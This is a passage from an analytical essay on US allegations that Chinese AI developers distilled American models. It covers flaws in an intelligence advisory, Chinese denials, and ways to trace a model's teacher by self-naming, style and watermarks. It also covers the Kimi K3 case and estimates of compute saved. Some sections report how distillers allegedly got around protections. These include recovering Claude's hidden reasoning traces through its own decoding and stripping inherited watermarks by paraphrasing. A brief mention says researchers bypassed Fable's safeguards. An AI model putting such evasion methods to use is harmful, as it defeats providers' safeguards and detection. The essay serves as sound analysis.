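The agencies' dates for DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the 12 teachers on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then. The agencies also list a "GPT-4 Mini", which could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The other nine came later. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so DeepSeek can't have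 distilled it by "mid-2025" for any purpose.

The agencies most likely mean the V3 and R1 families. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released further versions of V3 through the rest of the year. Those later models could have learned from most of the teachers on the list if the campaign lasted longer than the agencies state. But on that reading, the list does little to explain the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't write long reasoning traces before they answer, and o1, the OpenAI model that did so in late 2024, isn't on the list.

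The advisory has similar problems elsewhere. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, but the agencies list Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November, among the models MiniMax distilled to improve M2, so Gemini 3 Pro could only have helped later versions. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download for free, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it. These slips suggest that somebody compiled the lists without checking them closely, and a name on a list is weak evidence that a particular teacher trained a particular student. They don't show that the accusations are false, and intelligence agencies often can't publish their best evidence.

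The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had already explained in its technical report that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Adding the price of buying model outputs would hardly change the figure. At $10 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-4o output in late 2024, ten billion tokens would cost $100,000, or less than 2% of $5.6 million. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" includes what the American companies spent on building the models that produced the outputs.

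The agencies cite the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. They infer how much the collected outputs mattered from how much the companies collected, which would need some comparison with everything else the companies trained on. The agencies also infer that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated anything.

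### What Chinese researchers have published themselves

Chinese researchers have sometimes openly named the American models whose outputs they trained on. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for an investigation that AsiaOne published in November 2026. It concluded that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with companies building software to automate it and hiring people to prepare the material.

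The clearest case is the November 2024 Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper mentioned earlier. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, on examples built from about 5,000 of o1's answers. They reported that a model trained on such data outperformed o1-preview, the early version of o1, on the AIME mathematics competition. The researchers themselves stated where the outputs came from, which model they trained and how its scores changed, so all three claims have some support. The result is still narrow because it concerns competition mathematics and a model that was already capable. The researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

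Alibaba, one of the accused companies, also appears in the documents. In an April 2025 paper, its researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. This is better evidence than an accusation because it comes from the people who did the work, but it concerns small models trained on the outputs of older ones, and it doesn't confirm what Anthropic alleges about Alibaba in the spring of 2026. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of programming agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such teams. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

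An earlier Reuters review covered more than 80 papers and patents from military and security-linked institutions. Researchers at these institutions had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation, to make AI cheaper for factories to use. But AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents do not tell companies to distil American models. A factory that wants a small model to inspect its products could just as well distil a large Chinese model.

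Published papers are a poor guide to how often the leading developers distil American models for their main products, because a company that breaks a supplier's terms has more reason than a university group to leave the teacher model out of its account. The papers do show that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers saw no need to hide it, at least before it became a diplomatic issue.

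### Chinese denials and defences

Chinese officials have replied that the accusations are unfounded and that distillation is normal. The embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In July 2026, American officials threatened sanctions after accusing Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, remarks in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with commentary, that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese companies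 while arguing that it was widespread in both countries.

The two answers are compatible, since one can deny doing something and also think it harmless. But they leave unclear whether the ministry disputes that Chinese companies collected the outputs or only that doing so was wrong.

The ministry's July statement makes one factual argument, which is that Chinese companies release their models at nearly the same time as the leading American ones, and that some Chinese models are ahead in certain respects, such as front-end coding. The implication seems to be that a model can't learn from one that has only just been released. This is a fair point about particular pairs of models. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so V4 can't have learned from GPT-5.5. But it could have learned from earlier OpenAI models, and a developer that switches its requests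 to a new model within a day, as MiniMax allegedly did, doesn't need a long gap between releases.

The ministry gave a longer reply after the September advisory, available in English as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that lets models learn from one another, and accused the United States of defending a monopoly on computing power. It also called the broad geographic restrictions in the American companies' terms of service unfair and an abuse of a dominant position. The ministry offered to discuss the subject in the planned talks between the two governments, but threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

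The foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop its smears. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Mao did not address the allegations about individual companies. The Commerce Ministry's reply doesn't mention the errors in DeepSeek's list of teacher models either, though they would have been easy to criticize.

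Chinese officials seem to have been more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, according to an American official who described the meeting to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. The account comes only from the American side, and neither government commented on it.

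The companies have mostly kept quiet. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter.

DeepSeek did answer the original accusation about R1, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on the model in September 2025. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It added that the pretraining data for V3, the model it built R1 from, consisted of web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not included such text deliberately. It thus specifically denied copying reasoning, the most important part of the accusation, but the denial doesn't cover its later models or rule out that employees collected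 outputs for some other purpose. Like Anthropic's counts, the denial rests on records that outsiders can't inspect.

### American developers and academics do it too

The Commerce Ministry gave no examples of American companies that distil Chinese models, but they exist. Thinking Machines Lab used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi to train its own model, Inkling. Zyphra, another American start-up, has also trained on other developers' outputs. Olmo 3, the openly documented American model, was trained partly on reasoning traces generated by Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, and OpenThoughts used Alibaba's QwQ-32B as its teacher model.

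Fudan University's essay, which sets out the Chinese case at greater length than the ministry does, cites earlier examples. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made a model called Alpaca by fine-tuning on text from one of OpenAI's GPT models, and a group at Berkeley made Vicuna from users' conversations with ChatGPT, and nobody in Washington called that theft. The essay also cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Anysphere, but this is a different practice, because Anysphere continued training the published weights of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, rather than training on text the model had written.

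The usual American answer to the charge of double standards is that permission makes the difference. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to how the Chinese companies allegedly obtained access. Alpaca is an intermediate case. Its makers used a closed commercial model whose terms forbade competing products, but they paid for ordinary access and barred commercial use of the result.

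Chinese critics reply that American developers were not so careful about permission when they collected their own training data. Fudan University's essay mentions the authors who sued Anthropic for downloading about seven million pirated books. A California judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the authors' claims over the pirated copies go ahead, and Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion that September. No court has yet decided whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes intellectual property, and the existing law on books doesn't directly answer that question.

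## Can a model's behaviour show whose outputs it learned from?

Accusers and accused both rely on records that nobody else can inspect, but anyone can question a finished model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can also run the model without using the developer's servers. Models trained on another model's outputs tend to pick up its habits along with its skills, so outsiders look for those habits. They can ask a model which model it is, or compare its writing and mistakes with those of the models it may have learned from. They can also look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider deliberately puts into its model's text.

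### Asking a model who it is

A language model's only information about its own origins comes from its training data and instructions. If it was trained on thousands of conversations in which the assistant introduced itself as Claude, it may call itself Claude too. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, reports that DeepSeek V3 has called itself ChatGPT and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude.

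But many models misidentify themselves. In about 5,700 queries, 36 of the 102 models gave another model's name at least once. One was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave its name as ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and as DeepSeek in reply to another. The DeepSeek reply is more likely to come from chatbot answers on the Chinese web than from Anthropic distilling DeepSeek. Such answers are common there, and a model trained on enough of them will tend to complete the Chinese for "I am" with "DeepSeek".

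Bayes' rule puts a limit on how much one wrong name can show. Let *D* mean that a developer distilled a rival's model and *M* that its own model misnamed itself at least once:

P(*D* | *M*) = P(*M* | *D*) × P(*D*) / P(*M*)

P(*M* | *D*), the probability that a distilled model gives a wrong name, can't exceed 1, and in the survey P(*M*) was 36/102, or 35%. For a model picked at random from the survey, a wrong name can therefore multiply the probability of distillation by at most 2.8, which would raise a 20% probability to 57%. Giving the same wrong name repeatedly is stronger evidence, to the extent that fewer models do it.

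A correct answer proves even less, because developers can easily train a model to give the right name. In the *Data Explorer* from ZenMux, a company that sells access to many models, Claude Opus 4.8 named itself correctly in every English test but in only 67.3% of simplified Chinese tests. Anthropic's three later 5.5 models did so in every test in every language. A distiller can also replace "Claude" with its own model's name before training.

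The wrong name may also have passed through an intermediate model. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling partly on Kimi's outputs. If Kimi had learned from Claude, Inkling could call itself Claude even though its developer had never used Claude's outputs.

### Comparing style and mistakes

Habits of phrasing are harder to remove than names. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) trained a classifier to tell whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The differences persisted after another model rewrote or translated the text.

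A model trained on another model's outputs picks up these habits. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier could tell the fine-tuned models' outputs apart only about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Two models with the same style may therefore both have learned from a third, rather than one from the other.

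*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib et al., 2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates, using the student's summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions. Shared words and phrases were unreliable, but grammatical patterns worked better. For example, a student whose teacher often writes phrases like "a careful reading of" may write "a sharp rise in", which has the same sequence of article, adjective, noun and preposition but shares only the word "a". The method can only choose from the list, so it will pick the wrong model if the real teacher isn't on it.

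Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied two tests to well-known models in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. In one, they used adversarial prompts to make models contradict their official identities. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers. In the other, a language model rated how closely each model's responses resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5:

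| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own GPT models | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Doubao-Pro (ByteDance) | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 3.63 |

Lee and colleagues interpret high similarity as a sign of heavy distillation. Two Chinese models resembled GPT-4o almost as closely as models related to it did, which is suggestive evidence of distillation. But good solutions to a mathematics problem look alike even when the models that produced them learned from different sources, so the score partly measures competence. Llama 3.1 70B may have scored lower partly because it was a weaker model.

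Even shared mistakes, which seem more revealing, don't prove that one model learned from another's outputs, because models often make the same mistakes anyway. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A tester would need to show that a model shares more errors with its suspected teacher than with other models of similar ability.

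A newer approach compares models' answers to questions that have no right answer. *Kimi K2.6 Behavioral Fingerprint*, based on data from the 2026 paper *One Token Is Enough*, reports that Moonshot's K2.6 picked 37 in 12 of 30 requests for a random number between 1 and 100, and chose heads in 93% of coin flips. Competence can't explain a match between models on such questions. But people tend to pick 37 too, so models could get that preference from human writing. A convincing match would have to cover many choices, including some that are rare among other models.

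### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark lets a tester calculate how likely a match is to be a coincidence. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced a method in which the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The division at each position depends on the preceding tokens. The model then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

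Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each position. In a text of *n* tokens with *g* green ones, the test statistic is

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

Ordinary text gives a *z* close to zero. A student trained on watermarked text may learn a slight preference for green tokens. If 51% of the tokens it produces are green, a sample of 1,000 tokens gives a *z* of only 0.6, which could easily be chance. A sample of 40,000 gives a *z* of 4, and the probability of reaching that by chance is about three in 100,000. Real tests must also avoid counting repeated phrases as independent evidence.

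Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a watermark in one model's outputs can reveal that another model was trained on them. They generated instructions and answers with a watermarked seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and used them to fine-tune a first-generation Llama model of the same size. With access to the fine-tuned model's weights, they could detect the training with a probability of error below one in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

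A positive result of this kind would be much stronger evidence than a wrong name, but it would not show how the watermarked text reached the student. Google, for instance, watermarks text from Gemini, and users post that text online, where any developer's web crawler can pick it up. The student might also have learned from another model that had learned from Gemini.

A distiller can also remove the watermark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) eliminated inherited watermarks through targeted paraphrasing of the training text. They also removed them by counteracting the watermark as the student generated its answers, which preserved what the student had learned from the teacher.

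### The accusations against Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on several benchmarks, and Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using a sophisticated internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, CyberScoop reported. He published no data to support this. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT models.

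Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more technical-sounding claim on July 21, when he told Fox Business that many Chinese models carried "watermarks" of American ones, in remarks quoted by MeriTalk. He didn't name the models or explain how anyone had found the watermarks. If he meant statistical watermarks, the government or the companies could publish the number of tokens tested and the resulting *z* without revealing the key. He may have been using the word loosely, for signs such as K3 calling itself Claude. Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's defences against distillation but doesn't mention a watermark, though a company might prefer to keep one secret.

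K3 sometimes called itself Claude. The blog post *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) gives the widely repeated rate of 15%. That figure comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who got this answer in 7 of 48 attempts, most of which used the same wording of the question. The Qwen and GPT models he tested for comparison never called themselves Claude. In another test on July 17, K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 attempts. By July 20, it did so in none of 40, which suggests that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

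Anthropic's September report offers another explanation for at least some of these answers. It found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and returned Claude's replies as Kimi's. A user who asked "Kimi" for its name might therefore have received a truthful answer from Claude. Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights on July 27, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), so everyone who tested K3 before then had to use a hosted service. Testers can run a cleaner test with the published weights, because a copy on their own chips can't forward requests to Claude.

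Greenblatt also supplied the beginning of K3's reply, and K3 completed it with the exact identifiers that software uses to request particular Claude models, including the one for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Claude models don't give their own current identifiers, so this answer is unlikely to have come from forwarding the request to Claude. It suggests that K3's training data included records of Claude's outputs labelled with the model's name. Public code also contains such identifiers, but it contains those of other companies' models too, and K3 reproduced only Claude's.

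By two measures of style, however, K3 writes more like GPT-5.2 than like Claude. In tests meant to elicit lies, phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" appeared in 88% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses, 11% of K3's and none of GPT-5.2's. Em dashes appeared in none of Claude's responses, 95% of K3's and 92% of GPT-5.2's. K3 could have learned from both models, or Moonshot's own post-training could have covered up Claude's style.

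### Whether there was time to distil Fable

Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, ridiculed Kratsios's claim. Xia wrote that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. But ignacyr counts 37 days between the two releases, which puts Fable's launch on June 9.

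The two counts differ because Anthropic had to withdraw Fable soon after launch. Fortune reported that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on it after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. The controls came within days of the launch and forced Anthropic to shut off all access, according to techyes' *Trump anthropic feud mythos fable white house*. Xia was probably counting from the day access returned.

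| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| June 12 | Anthropic shuts off access (date inferred from "Friday") |
| July 1 | Access probably returns |
| July 16 | Moonshot releases K3 through its chatbot and API |
| July 27 | Date Moonshot set for publishing the weights |

Moonshot therefore had about 18 days, split across two periods, in which it could have collected Fable's outputs. That is far too short to have built K3 from them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, and Moonshot must have pretrained most or all of it before Fable's launch.

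Fine-tuning an almost finished model is much quicker than building one. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, even the three days in June would have yielded 750,000 exchanges, nearly the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, with more than a month left for training. If Moonshot trained on a million examples of 5,000 tokens each, and K3 uses 100 billion parameters per token, the training would take 6 × 100 billion × 5 billion = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in about two hours, or within a day at a tenth of that speed. Xia's argument therefore rules out only the claim that Moonshot built the whole model after seeing Fable.

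Fable's full reasoning would have been harder to get, because Claude's API returns a coded reference to the full reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. Anthropic reports that Moonshot recovered traces by saving the references and asking Claude, in a new session, to turn them back into text. But Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models. The only distillation case in Anthropic's report that involves Fable or its more powerful sibling Mythos is Z.ai's abandoned attempt to distil Fable's hacking skills. The timing would have allowed Moonshot to use Fable late in K3's development, but the public evidence points to older Claude models. K2.5 was already introducing itself as Claude in January, months before Fable existed.

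Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled", and the behavioural evidence hardly supports anything more precise. A small part of the training data can leave a trace of the teacher's behaviour (5% in Sander and colleagues' study), and that part may have added little to the student's abilities. The trace can also disappear while the abilities remain, as Pan and colleagues found with student models that kept what they had learned after the watermark was gone. Even if K3 had called itself Claude every time, that wouldn't show how much work Claude's outputs had saved Moonshot.

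## How much compute does distillation save in controlled experiments?

A developer can measure how much a teacher's outputs help by training the same model twice, once with them and once without. DeepSeek did this on a small scale in January 2025. It used its own R1 as the teacher, so nobody disputes where the outputs came from. The student was the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained but not post-trained.

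### One model, trained in two ways

DeepSeek trained one copy of the model with reinforcement learning alone. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in mathematics, programming and science. DeepSeek fine-tuned another copy, without reinforcement learning, on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. About three quarters of the examples were reasoning problems that an intermediate version of R1 had solved correctly. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came partly from the older V3's training data.

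DeepSeek reported the scores in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming-contest problems. The distilled copy scored higher than the copy trained with reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks. DeepSeek seems to have done the reinforcement learning well enough for a fair comparison, because the copy trained that way scored about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own early reasoning model of the same size.

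DeepSeek did not publish the compute for either copy, but the rules for counting FLOP allow a rough comparison. DeepSeek trained on the examples two or three times, so fine-tuning took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating the examples took another 0.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the wrong answers DeepSeek threw away. The reinforcement learning used at least 5.1 million attempts. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, generating and training on them took about 8 × 32 billion × 25.6 billion ≈ 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or two to three times as much as distillation.

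The compute saving factor, however, compares the compute needed to reach the same score, and reinforcement learning never got the model to 72.6% on AIME. On the same guess, the factor for that score must be higher than two or three, and it has no upper limit if reinforcement learning would never have reached that score.

The advantage of distillation probably also depends on the student's size. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of DeepSeek's own models with seven and 16 billion parameters, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics did improve, but only to 22.3%. V3's base model, which has 671 billion parameters, went from 15.6% to 77.9% with reinforcement learning alone, overtaking the distilled 32-billion-parameter model. The main models of the accused Chinese developers are closer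 to V3's size, so these developers may have less to gain from imitation than the 32-billion-parameter experiment suggests.

DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that "advancing beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

It also fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on the same examples:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
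|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student scored higher than GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but far lower in science and programming. Some of the two smallest students' mathematical ability predated distillation, because DeepSeek built them from Qwen models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.

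### How Epoch AI turned scores into compute

Epoch AI used these distilled Qwen models for the estimate in its April 2026 essay. It divided the pretraining compute an ordinary model needs to match a distilled model's test score by the distilled model's own pretraining compute. The distilled models needed several times less compute on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude less on MATH.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained the students with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text, although a footnote in the essay describes them as having learned from R1's full probabilities. The use of text makes the result more relevant to developers that distil a rival's model, because they also get text from an API.

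The two tests give such different answers largely because scores rise with compute at different rates. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds *b* points to a test score, and that distillation adds Δ points. Then distillation is worth as much as multiplying the compute by

10^(Δ/*b*)

When bigger models score barely higher than small ones on a test, any other improvement looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. For example, a 20-point gain is equivalent to about 3 times the compute if a tenfold increase in compute adds 40 points, but 100 times the compute if a tenfold increase adds only 10.

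MATH is closer to that kind of test. Among the distilled models, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters adds 28 points on GPQA Diamond but only ten on MATH-500, partly because the MATH-500 scores are already close to 100%. A model can also solve most competition problems with school mathematics if it works carefully and checks its steps, and it can learn those habits from examples. But a question about organic chemistry may depend on a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining, and 800,000 examples can't supply many such facts.

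### A saving factor from published numbers

Published figures for Meta's Llama models show how much the choice of test matters. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, list the training compute and scores of two Llama models, along with those of an eight-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's examples:

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
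|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.49 × 10²³ | 30.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 6.55 × 10²⁴ | 46.7% | 22.5% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 8.34 × 10²⁰ for distillation | 49% | 50.4% |

The researchers, from the computer maker Lenovo, conclude that creating an eight-billion-parameter model by distillation is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training an ordinary one. But this figure, like the factor of nearly 4,000 mentioned earlier, leaves out the compute used to pretrain the student.

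Their figure for the distillation step is about right, but only because two errors nearly cancel. They assume 750 tokens per example when the average was 5,355, and they count all of R1's parameters when it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With both errors corrected, and two or three passes through the examples, the distillation step takes 7 to 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This adds about 0.1% to the student's pretraining compute, for a combined total of 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

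How much compute would an ordinary Llama need to match the distilled one? The 70-billion-parameter model took 8.7 times as much and still scored lower on both tests. If scores keep rising with compute at the rate between the two ordinary models, then:

- on GPQA Diamond, tenfold compute adds 17.3 points, distillation added 18.6, and the saving factor is 10^(18.6/17.3) ≈ 12
- on AIME, tenfold compute adds 13.3 points, distillation added 40.4, and the saving factor is 10^(40.4/13.3) ≈ 1,100

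The factor for the same student is therefore 12 or 1,100, depending on the test. Extrapolating from a line through two points is crude, especially for AIME, where the line extends to more than a hundred times the larger model's compute.

A more serious problem is that no developer would try to reach 50% on AIME by pretraining a model with a thousand times as much compute. It would use reinforcement learning, which got Qwen2.5-32B to 47% with around 10²² FLOP. The factor of 1,100 mostly reflects the value of learning to reason at length, and distillation is only one way to learn that. Epoch AI's figure for MATH has the same weakness to the extent that the ordinary models it compared hadn't learned to reason at length.

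Distillation saves almost no total compute when the alternative is reinforcement learning. Adding the estimated compute for each kind of post-training to the earlier figure of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining a model of Qwen2.5-32B's size gives totals of 2.007 × 10²⁴ with reinforcement learning and about 2.002 × 10²⁴ with distillation, a ratio of 1.002. Even if reinforcement learning needed a hundred times more compute to match the distilled model, the ratio would be only 1.3. It would be larger for a developer that spends a large part of its compute on reinforcement learning, because distillation could then replace more of the total.

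### Why Epoch AI settles on "several-fold"

Because single tests are unreliable, Epoch AI also looked for cases in which a model kept roughly 95% of the original performance across many subjects. It found two, and neither is a controlled experiment.

Olmo 3's developers trained it partly on other models' outputs. Epoch AI writes that it outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, which would mean about a sixth of the training compute for models of equal size. The developers' paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), makes a more modest claim, describing their reasoning model as close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 models of similar size and "narrowing the gap" to them.

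Epoch AI treats a factor of six as the upper limit on distillation's contribution, because the developers also improved other parts of the training. This holds only if the Qwen models were not distilled themselves. If Alibaba also trained them on text from other models, the comparison is between distilled models, and the full benefit of distillation could exceed six.

The sixfold figure also leaves out the compute needed to generate the training text. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3 would have used about six trillion. Pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or around 840,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at the speed that Wani and colleagues assume. As mentioned earlier, the Olmo 3 team used millions of chip-hours for synthetic data alone. Some of those chips were probably slower than H100s, but generating the data may well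 have taken as much compute as pretraining the model. When a developer buys its text from a rival, the rival's chips do this computation instead of its own.

The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI takes to be distilled from larger ones. Their speed suggests they have several times fewer parameters, though OpenAI doesn't disclose the numbers. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, which people may seldom ask in such comparisons.

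Epoch AI bases its guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold mainly on these two cases. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. It also notes that one case saves tokens while the other saves parameters. Training compute is proportional to both under the 6*ND* rule, so the two savings are easier to compare than Epoch AI suggests. The larger uncertainty is how much of either saving came from distillation.

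### When ordinary training catches up

The most systematic experiments concern pretraining. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token instead of learning from the text alone. The researchers, most of them at Apple, then measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicted text it hadn't seen. They found that the student's loss follows a formula of this form:

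*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *g* × (*A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ)ᵞ

*L*ₜ is the teacher's loss, *N* is the student's number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The rest of the formula is the gap between student and teacher, which shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor *g* grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Up to a point, a better teacher makes a better student, but beyond that point the gap grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, and the student gets worse. The fitted formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%.

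If the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation produces a better model than ordinary pretraining until the student's own compute reaches a certain threshold. Beyond that, ordinary pretraining catches up and then does better. With enough text, ordinary pretraining produces the best possible model of a given size, while distillation does so only if the teacher suits the student perfectly. The threshold rises with the student's size.

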